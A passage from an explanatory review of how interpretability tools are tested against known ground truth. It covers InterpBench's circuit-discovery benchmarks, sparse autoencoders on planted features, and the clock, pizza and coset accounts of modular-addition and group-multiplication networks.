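The circuits did less well on their own. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside a circuit with average activations, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks and was 52.5% and 0% on the two tasks with numerical outputs. The 0% was for the fraction program, where an answer counted as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more. About 84% of its answers were within 0.25 of the correct value, but 0.25 is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues suggest that replacing so many activations at once pushes the network outside its normal range. Contributions from many parts, each too small to matter alone, might also add up.

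InterpBench's trained networks resemble ordinary ones more than compiled networks do. For the fraction program, the weight distribution of the InterpBench network diverged from that of an ordinarily trained network by 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled network, on a measure where 0 means identical. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC at many thresholds, ablated the parts it rejected and recorded the accuracy each time. Averaged over five tasks, these results correlated with those for ordinary networks at 0.80 for InterpBench networks and 0.57 for compiled ones. These comparisons cover only the weights and the response to one tool, so they don't show whether the networks represent information as ordinary ones do.

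The training method doesn't always succeed. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add networks for 30 more programs. 21 of the networks failed to reproduce their program on held-out inputs, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight networks. A benchmark built this way therefore favours programs that a transformer can easily learn in the prescribed form.

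### Which circuit-discovery methods did best?

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main networks: ACDC, SP, a version of SP with switches on edges instead of whole parts, edge attribution patching (EAP), and EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of every swap at once. EAP-IG combines gradients from several points between the original activation and its replacement.

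ACDC and EAP-IG performed best, followed closely by edge-level SP, then ordinary SP, and finally EAP. The table compares ACDC's areas under the ROC curve with those of each other method. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means no difference.

| ACDC compared with | Effect size | p-value |
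|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| SP | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.099 |
| Edge-level SP | 0.54 | 0.028 |

The advantage over edge-level SP is tiny and would not be statistically significant after correcting for the ten pairwise comparisons among the five methods. The comparison with ordinary SP is also somewhat unfair, because SP selects parts rather than edges, and the scoring counted every edge between two selected parts as if SP had chosen it.

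The way Gupta and colleagues trained the networks may also have affected the ranking. They found that gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until every intervention test was perfect. Small gradients could explain why EAP and SP, which use gradients, did badly, while ACDC was unaffected because it makes the swaps and measures the results. But EAP-IG also uses gradients, and it did almost as well as ACDC.

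*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counts edge errors on the same 16 tasks. EAP-IG missed an average of 1.65 true edges per network, and a new method, CircuitLasso, missed 1.90. Each method made just over two errors per network in total, and most were missed edges rather than false ones (75% for EAP-IG and about 81% for CircuitLasso).

### Objections about realism

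The most obvious objection to compiled networks is that they are too easy, because each variable has its own dimensions and a tool can succeed by reading individual numbers. Lindner and colleagues accept this and treat passing as a minimum requirement, not proof that a tool works. They also suggest rotating the residual stream, which would spread each variable over many dimensions without changing the computation. But rotation would not make the programs more like language processing. RASP programs give one definite output, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and many of its parts only slightly raise or lower those probabilities.

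Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are small and perform only one task each. They argue that the benchmark is still useful as a worst-case test, because a tool that cannot find accurate circuits in these networks will not give faithful results on advanced language models. The small gradients are a reason to doubt this argument, because EAP may have failed due to a side effect of the training method and could do better on an ordinary network. Only tests on large models can show whether the tools rank in the same order there.

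InterpBench supplies the list of true edges with each network, so developers can also tune their tools to the benchmark. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark with a track for finding circuits, scores submissions on a private test set instead.

### Attribution methods and automated descriptions

Input-attribution methods score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Researchers have often tested them by planting a clue in the training data, such as an image background that gives away the label, and checking whether the method highlights it. This test works only if the network learned to use the clue, and researchers can avoid this uncertainty by setting the weights by hand. In 2020, Hao tested five attribution methods on "white-box" LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, with weights set by hand to solve their tasks perfectly. All five methods failed to produce the expected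 explanations. AttributionLab combines hand-set weights with specially designed data, and XAI-Units adapts unit tests from software engineering, using small networks that each have a particular known behaviour.

Knowing the algorithm doesn't always settle what the right attribution is. Suppose a network outputs 1 when at least one of its two inputs is 1, and both inputs are 1. Removing either input leaves the output at 1, so a method that scores inputs by removing them one at a time gives both a score of zero. Those scores correctly describe the effect of removing one input, but someone who expects the two inputs to share the credit would call them a failure.

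FIND, a benchmark that Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues published in 2023, tests tools that automatically describe neurons or other parts of a network in words. As Gupta and colleagues explain, the tool chooses inputs for a function, receives the outputs and describes what the function does. Its description can be compared with the known definition. InterpBench cannot be used to grade such descriptions, although its networks are about as simple as FIND's functions. Because the tool has access only to inputs and outputs, FIND tests whether the tool can identify a function, but not whether it can identify the algorithm that computes the function.

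### Sparse autoencoders on planted features

InterpBench is also a poor test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Gupta and colleagues left them out because each network has too few features, the separate quantities an SAE is meant to find. Researchers instead test SAEs on artificial activations built from directions they chose themselves.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs with 3,200 directions, some much more common than others, and three of the designs failed. In an easier version of the test, every direction appeared equally often, in about one vector in 160, but the same three designs did even worse. They reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the true directions. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

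The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same test. It differs only slightly from BatchTopK, in that it uses a fixed number of dictionary entries for every vector (20 in this test), while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions. But TopK still missed more than half of the directions when the frequencies varied.

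Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested an older SAE design that encourages sparsity by penalising large coefficients. The data contained 256 directions in vectors of 64 numbers, and the average number of directions active at a time was at most about eight. In some settings, certain directions appeared only when a "parent" direction did, as "dog" implies "animal". Theory for a case with two directions predicts that the best dictionary under such a penalty merges parent and child into one entry. Plascencia wanted to know when training would recover the true directions and when it would merge them.

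None of the 200 SAE training runs recovered all 256 directions, and none merged a pair. Full recovery required a separate dictionary entry for each direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. In the best of the ten settings, the SAEs matched an average of 3.6% of the directions, although they reproduced the data almost perfectly. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference. Plascencia then ran 3,300 more fits with a faster training procedure and again found no recoveries or merges, but 1,100 of these had only 128 dictionary entries and so could not have recovered all 256 directions.

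These SAEs used 10 to 28 times as large a share of their dictionary at once as the true description would, so a user who checked sparsity would have noticed a problem. The same check would not have revealed a problem with the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, which used the correct number of entries.

Planted data favour SAEs in one way, because each vector is a sum of a few fixed directions, which researchers only suppose is true of real activations. But the planted directions are random, and might be harder to recover than the ones a trained network uses. Plascencia used only one set of directions and one SAE design, and notes that other researchers have argued that such sparse features are recoverable in principle. The result is therefore evidence against this design and training method under these conditions, not against all SAEs.

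## What does a network compute when it learns modular addition?

Unlike compiled networks and planted features, which contain only what researchers put into them, a freely trained network may learn a method that nobody anticipated. The best-studied example is modular addition.

The task is to compute a + b mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. Adding hours on a clock face is the case p = 12. The textbook algorithm adds the two numbers and subtracts p if the sum is p or more. For p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9 and the answer is 2. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer uses trigonometry instead. A researcher guided by the textbook algorithm would therefore search the network for the wrong intermediate result, the plain sum 9.

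### Adding angles

If the numbers 0 to p − 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, each step from one to the next is a turn of w = 2π/p. The number a sits at angle wa, and its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). Turning through wa and then wb gives the angle w(a + b). Adding p to a number adds one full turn, which leads back to the same point. When p = 7, for example, 9 and 2 are the same point, so there is no need to subtract p from a sum that is too large.

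The network works with coordinates rather than angles, so it has to combine them with the addition formulas:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the right answer scores 1 and every other candidate scores less. The scoring step is easy because, for each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the network can store as weights. Multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b is harder, because a linear layer can't multiply its inputs.

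When p is prime, the method works equally well with steps k times as large, so that w = 2πk/p. The number k is called the frequency. A network can also use several frequencies and add up their scores. For p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the scores are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
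| Both | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer scores only 0.38 higher than the nearest wrong answers. Those answers score low at k = 2, so using both frequencies widens the gap to 1.60. The network turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, as attention does, so the gaps between scores determine the probabilities. A network with one frequency could get the same gap by making its scores about four times as large, but that would take larger weights.

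A single frequency is even less adequate when there are more numbers on the circle. For p = 113, the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.998 and the correct answer gets 1, whichever frequency the network uses. At k = 14, that wrong answer is 8 away from the correct one. Adding k = 35 separates the two, because the same wrong answer scores −0.99 there. An answer 16 away still scores high at both frequencies, but it scores negative at k = 52.

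### What Nanda and colleagues found

Nanda and colleagues used p = 113 and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Their one-layer transformer had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It read a, b and an equals sign, and gave its answer at the equals sign. Each number entered as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

The activations rose and fell regularly as a and b increased. This suggested using a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of 113 numbers as a constant plus cosine and sine waves at 56 frequencies. A random list would need all 56, but the embedding matrix, which turns each input number into a vector, had substantial weight at only six. Later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

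The matrix that leads from the MLP neurons to the output scores had a rank of about 10, meaning that it responds to only ten directions in the neurons' activations. These were a cosine and a sine direction for each of the five frequencies. Along them, the activations closely followed cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which accounted for 93–98% of the variation. For example, the two largest terms along the cosine direction for k = 14 were

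44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb),

which is almost exactly 44 times the addition formula. Most individual neurons also worked at a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation.

Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss, the error that training tries to reduce:

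| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly would give a loss of 4.73, so the network cannot do the task without the ten directions. The five cosines, with only five fitted weights, reproduced 95% of the variation in 1.4 million scores. They also performed better than the network, so the formula does not describe it exactly, and the other 5% of the variation includes something that slightly hurts performance. These differences are tiny because the network already gives the right answer with near-certainty. It also makes almost no mistakes, so researchers cannot check whether the formula predicts its errors.

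Four more networks with different seeds used the same method with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies mostly differed from network to network. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of data. They report that every network trained with weight decay (a constant pull of the weights towards zero) that generalised learned some version of the algorithm. But in one network trained on 80% of the pairs, cosines at two frequencies explained only 64% of the variation in the scores. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had embeddings spread over many frequencies.

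The random starting weights seem to determine which frequencies a network uses. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in networks with a single hidden layer, the frequencies in each neuron compete during training. The one that comes to dominate is usually one that starts out strong, with its input and output waves nearly aligned. The proof assumes small starting weights and neurons that square their input. With p = 23 and 512 neurons, the paper's trained networks used all 11 available frequencies, whereas the transformer used 5 of 56. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) notes that most theoretical work builds solutions from every frequency and leaves open why some trained networks use only a few.

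### Grokking

The transformer took time to learn the trigonometric method. It soon got every training pair right but failed on unseen pairs, where its accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". In these experiments, grokking required limited training data and either weight decay or dropout. When trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalised immediately.

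Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could track its progress during the delay. They measured restricted loss, which is the error when the output scores keep only the five frequencies, and excluded loss, which is the error on the training pairs when the scores keep everything except those frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary losses barely changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. This suggests that the network was gradually switching from memorised answers to the trigonometric method. Weight decay then removed the rest of the memorised solution, and the loss on unseen pairs suddenly dropped.

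He and colleagues also describe three stages, but weight decay has a different role in the second. In their network, the weights kept growing while performance on unseen pairs first improved, and weight decay mainly removed each neuron's weaker frequencies. In the transformer, the weights were already shrinking before that improvement. Both accounts could be right, because the networks differed in design, modulus and the share of data used for training.

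Restricted and excluded loss use frequencies taken from the finished network, and they don't predict when the jump will happen. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) proposes a measure that doesn't need a list of frequencies. Their "Fourier fraction" is the share of variation in the hidden activations that depends only on a + b mod p. They trained 20 one-hidden-layer networks with p = 31. Over a period chosen in advance, the training loss varied by less than 8% in each run, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. The Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Despite its name, this measure would also rise in a network that reached the answer without using waves, so it tracks progress on the task rather than the use of one algorithm.

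### How can an MLP layer multiply?

In their original explanation of the transformer, Nanda and colleagues could describe the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons turned one into the other. Two attention heads did some of the multiplication, at frequencies 35 and 52, while the other two mainly amplified the waves. The MLP layer had to do the rest of the multiplication, but each of its neurons only adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

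Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained this step for a simpler transformer with p = 59. Its attention was fixed and gave a and b equal weight, a design that leads to a variant called the "pizza" algorithm. The MLP layer then receives averages such as

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2).

The second factor has half the angle that the output needs, so the MLP layer has to double it.

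Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own phase φ, which shifts its wave along. Leaving aside the factor with a − b, the neuron's input follows cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ). Its effect on the score of c follows cos(wc + 2φ), so the output phase is twice the input phase. If there were a neuron for every possible phase, their combined effect would be

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

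where φ runs over a full circle. This is the score the network needs.

The identity can be proved by substituting u = w(a + b)/2 + φ, which turns the second cosine into cos(2u − w(a + b − c)). ReLU restricts the integral to values of u between −π/2 and π/2, where cos(u) is positive. Expanding the second cosine gives a sin(2u) term and a cos(2u) term. The sin(2u) term integrates to zero because its values at u and −u cancel. The cos(2u) term gives cos(w(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos(u) cos(2u), which is ⅔.

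A real layer has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral, just as adding up thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The neuron's phase sets the rectangle's position, and its weights set the width.

In Yip and colleagues' main network, this approximation was off by only 3–5%. They also proved upper limits on the error for every input without running the network on every pair. These limits were much looser, at 48–70%, but still below the 100% error of an explanation that predicts nothing. The limits exceed the actual error partly because the phases are unevenly spaced. For one frequency, the spacings averaged 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.049, almost as irregular as points scattered at random. Errors in neighbouring regions partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues could not find an efficient way to account for this cancellation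 in the proof.

The explanation fit some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. In 78 of those 100, the doubling of phases held closely at all the main frequencies. The integral also omits weaker waves at twice each neuron's main frequency, which help when the factor containing a − b is close to zero.

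He et al. describe a similar cancellation for neurons that square their input. Each neuron contributes the correct cosine plus unwanted terms that depend on its phase, and these terms cancel when the phases are evenly spread. Unlike the textbook method, even an ideal network that uses every frequency still boosts two wrong answers, 2a and 2b (mod p), half as much as the right one. For p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the right answer, 2, scores 2.5, while 3 and 1 score 0.75 and the others score −1, in units that depend on the size of the weights.

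He and colleagues also tested the trained network by replacing its ReLU activation with other functions. Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 part should cancel across evenly spread phases, only |x| should matter. The network did remain 100% accurate with |x|, and also with x². With x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance level.

### The same method in a recurrent network

Rangamani trained a recurrent network on 30% of the pairs with p = 113 and found the same kind of waves, at six frequencies, although a network without attention might well have learned a different method. When Rangamani projected the final hidden state onto the directions that the output layer uses, the results matched combinations of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) with errors of 0.3–1.7%.

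The weights also had low rank. The hidden state contained 256 numbers, but the embedding, input and output matrices needed only 12 directions each for perfect accuracy, two per frequency. The matrix that carries the hidden state from one step to the next needed 32. The paper doesn't explain what the extra directions do, or how the network multiplies the waves using tanh, the function its neurons apply in place of ReLU.

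Removing any one frequency left the accuracy at 99.4% or higher, because the network could still find the answer with the others. Removing them one after another gave a very different result:

| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 87.3% |
| 4 | 28.3% |
| 5 | 6.2% |
| 6 | 0.9% (chance) |

In the transformer, removing any one of the five frequencies clearly raised the loss. Loss is a more sensitive measure than accuracy because it rises when the network assigns less probability to the right answer, even if it still gives that answer.

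### Which tools needed a hint?

Researchers found parts of this structure with general-purpose tools alone. In 2022, before the algorithm was known, Ziming Liu and colleagues plotted the number embeddings along their two main directions of variation and saw the numbers arranged in a circle. The circle appears only if both directions belong to the same frequency. The two directions belonged to different frequencies in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, so the same plot would not have shown a circle.

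Rangamani found the low rank using singular value decomposition, which ranks the directions in a matrix by strength. In the output matrix, the decomposition also separated the 12 directions into six pairs, one per frequency, but identifying the pairs required a Fourier transform. In other matrices, single directions mixed frequencies. For instance, the strongest direction in the embedding combined frequencies 47 and 29.

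*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to automate more of the search. It discards directions that don't affect the next layer and rotates the rest so that each interacts with as few others as possible. On a modular-addition transformer, it isolated the relevant directions better than ranking them by variation alone. But the researchers still used a Fourier transform to label the directions, and they chose the network they display from five seeds.

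The frequency ablations and the restricted and excluded losses all depend on first choosing the Fourier basis. That choice came from noticing regular patterns in the activations, not from the textbook method, so the ground truth for these networks is itself the product of interpretability work.

Knowing the algorithm can still help explain why a tool struggles. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a test of crosscoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders, with an added penalty that pushes each neuron to serve mainly one dictionary entry. On a modular-addition transformer, the reconstruction error rose sharply once the largest entry accounted for more than about 60% of a neuron's total. The researchers had expected such a limit because the network needs both the sine and the cosine that each neuron carries.

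## What if several different algorithms fit the same network?

The trigonometric method that Nanda and colleagues found adds two angles by multiplying waves. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call it the "clock" in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They report that transformers with a slightly different design learn modular addition by another method, the "pizza", which doesn't multiply the waves for the two numbers together. Other researchers have since argued that the two methods are the same algorithm, so graders may disagree about whether a tool that reports a clock is right.

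### Averaging instead of multiplying

Both methods place the numbers on a circle. The clock then finds the point at the angle w(a + b), while the pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 + 3, 0 + 4 and 10 + 6 all give 4, and all three midpoints lie on the line from 2 to 8. The network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it falls in. To do this, it doubles the angle w(a + b)/2, the step that Yip and colleagues explained as an approximate integral. A cruder method approximates cos(2t) with |cos(t)| − |sin(t)|, since ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values.

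The two methods give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks all the scores when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, as are 2 and 8, so the midpoint of each pair is the centre. Later steps therefore can't distinguish the two pairs, even though the first adds up to 8 and the second to 10. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

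Using several frequencies solves this problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. For p = 7, the factor is:

| Difference a − b | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

### Telling a pizza from a clock

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always gives a and b equal weight.

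The first test measured how the score of an answer responds to small changes in the vectors for a and b. The pizza algorithm adds the two vectors first, so the same small change to either one has the same effect. The clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The average cosine similarity between the responses to changes in a and in b was 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the ordinary one.

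Zhong and colleagues next took the correct answer's score and divided its typical variation among pairs with the same a − b by its variation among all pairs. A low ratio means that the score depends mainly on a − b, as it does in the pizza algorithm. The ratio was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

Finally, they removed every circle but one from the embedding. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to about a third, and it got every pair wrong at certain values of a − b. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With one circle left, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula for 75%.

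To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained transformers whose attention was a mixture of constant and ordinary. Mostly constant attention led to pizzas and mostly ordinary attention led to clocks, with a fairly sharp switch in between. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn a clock, perhaps because their larger linear layers could do more of the computation. But the design does not fully determine the algorithm, since after several attempts the researchers also got a pizza from a very wide transformer with fully ordinary attention.

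These comparisons leave out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles clean enough to meet a strict cut-off. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain these networks' algorithms. A tool that could report only "clock" or "pizza" might be wrong about many of them.

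### Are they the same algorithm?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem splits a modular addition into smaller ones. For example, addition modulo 12 splits into addition modulo 3 and addition modulo 4, because 12 = 3 × 4 and 3 and 4 have no common factor greater than 1.

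Suppose we want to add 10 and 7 on a 12-hour clock. Both numbers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so their sum leaves 2. When divided by 4, 10 leaves 2 and 7 leaves 3. These remainders add up to 5, so the sum leaves 1. The hours that leave 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11. The hours that leave 1 when divided by 4 are 1, 5 and 9. Only 5 is on both lists, so the answer is 5 o'clock.

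Each of these lists is a coset, a set of numbers equally spaced around the circle. A wave can pick out a coset by having the same value at all its members, as a cosine that repeats every three hours does at 2, 5, 8 and 11. But a prime modulus has no smaller factors except 1, so no wave repeats before it has gone through all the numbers. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a group of numbers that are neighbours in the order in which the numbers appear on the wave's circle.

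With p = 7, the k = 1 wave that peaks at 0 is positive at 6, 0 and 1. The k = 2 wave with the same peak is positive at 3, 0 and 4. Again, only one number, 0, is on both lists. A network adds up the heights of the waves instead of comparing lists, but the right answer still gets the highest total because every wave peaks there.

This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it has m randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

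m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For a 90% chance of a lead of one-tenth of the maximum score, six frequencies are enough when n = 113, and 13 are enough when n is a million. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. When the modulus was 66, which has factors, the networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets.

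McCracken and colleagues also found that a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding uses all the frequencies, while networks with a trainable embedding or more hidden layers use far fewer. The researchers don't know why.

The unifying claim is weaker than it sounds. The definition allows an approximate coset to be any length, and McCracken and colleagues note in their proof that every wave-shaped neuron satisfies their theorem. Once we know that neurons follow waves, their response to approximate cosets tells us little more. The claim is also consistent with Zhong and colleagues' measurements. If the claim is right, the clock and the pizza are two ways to carry out the same plan, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures.

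Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that clocks do not arise in practice. They start from a model in which the input to each first-layer neuron is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the neurons with a given frequency together carry only two independent quantities, and the input pairs form a disc, as the midpoints do in the pizza algorithm. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the neurons carry four independent quantities, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In an ideal clock algorithm, the pairs would form a circle because only a + b would matter.

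They then examined one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the plotted group of neurons, and the pairs (a, b) formed a disc. A torus appeared in networks that received the vectors for a and b side by side instead of added together.

The model cannot rule out clocks, because one of its assumptions is that no first-layer neuron receives a wave in a + b. The case therefore rests on the measurements, which are less clear-cut than the conclusion. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks receive such a wave, which fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that two attention heads did part of the multiplication. Zhong and colleagues' tests also still partly separate the two designs. On a statistical measure where 0 means no difference, the designs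 differed by 0.77 on the test of small changes and 0.21 on the test of a − b, but by only 0.07 in how closely each neuron's two phases matched. Both kinds of network may therefore multiply, but to different degrees.

### Shuffling cards

Researchers have also disagreed about networks that combine rearrangements. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways. The network receives two of these rearrangements and must name the single one with the same effect as doing both in turn. Rearrangements form a mathematical group, as the numbers in modular addition do, but with rearrangements the order of the two inputs matters.

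Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks through representation theory, which assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each rearrangement x so that combining rearrangements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. On their account, the network multiplies the matrices for its inputs x and y and scores each candidate z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z)⁻¹, which is largest for the right answer. The clock is the special case in which the matrices are rotations of a circle. They supported this account by analysing the weights and output scores and by running ablations.

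Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that track where individual cards go. For example, a neuron that checks whether card 1 ends up in position 5 receives one value that depends on where the first rearrangement puts card 1, and another that depends on which position the second rearrangement moves to position 5.

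| Position in between | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from the first rearrangement | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Value from the second rearrangement | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the first rearrangement puts card 1 in position 2 and the second moves position 2 to position 5, the values 2 and −2 add to 0. If the second moves position 4 to position 5 instead, the sum is 4, so the neuron is active and card 1 does not end up in position 5. ReLU turns negative sums into 0, but other neurons with the signs reversed can be active for them. The 25 combinations of card and position are enough to identify any rearrangement. The cosets here are sets of rearrangements that treat a card or position the same way, such as all those that put card 1 in position 2.

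Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of the five-card group and found that most neurons took almost exactly one value on each coset of some subgroup. Neurons that used the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type, although these neurons often shared a representation. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is 1 or −1.

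Stander and colleagues also tested their coset account by intervening on the network. Reversing the sign of one rearrangement's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both had no effect. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that Chughtai and colleagues' account does not predict this last result. But He and colleagues' modular-addition networks also kept working with an absolute value, even though their prime modulus has no useful exact cosets, so the result isn't specific to the coset account.

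Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. An example with four cards shows how both descriptions can be correct. If we put one card at each corner of a tetrahedron, every rearrangement of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, which a 3 × 3 matrix describes. These movements always take corners to corners, so a neuron that follows one corner depends both on the entries of the matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and on where one card goes, as Stander and colleagues found.

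For five cards, the corners become five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron uses two corners, b and b′, and adds this to the score of z:

−(b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU(b · ρ(x)v − v · ρ(y)b′)

The direction v is the same for all the neurons in the circuit. A complete circuit has one neuron for every pair of the five corners, or 25 in total. This explains why networks learn one of the group's two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, which had puzzled researchers. The less common representation needs at least ten points instead of five, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

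Wu and colleagues also tested each account by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights. A good explanation should make this faster than checking all 14,400 input pairs. On 100 five-card networks, the program based on their own account took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and nothing for most of the others. Many of those lacked neurons for some pairs of corners or used different directions v in different neurons. The program based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks.

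A guarantee of zero does not refute the coset account, because Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a program and may have made the program too pessimistic. Stander and colleagues' interventions did not settle the question either. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results pointed in the same direction.

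### How many explanations can fit?

In tiny networks, researchers can count the explanations that pass standard tests. Besides finding the 85 circuits in the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where interchange interventions would match them perfectly. They found 159, including some for each algorithm. Together with the interpretations of the 85 circuits, this makes more than 45,000 explanations of one network, most of them incompatible with one another.

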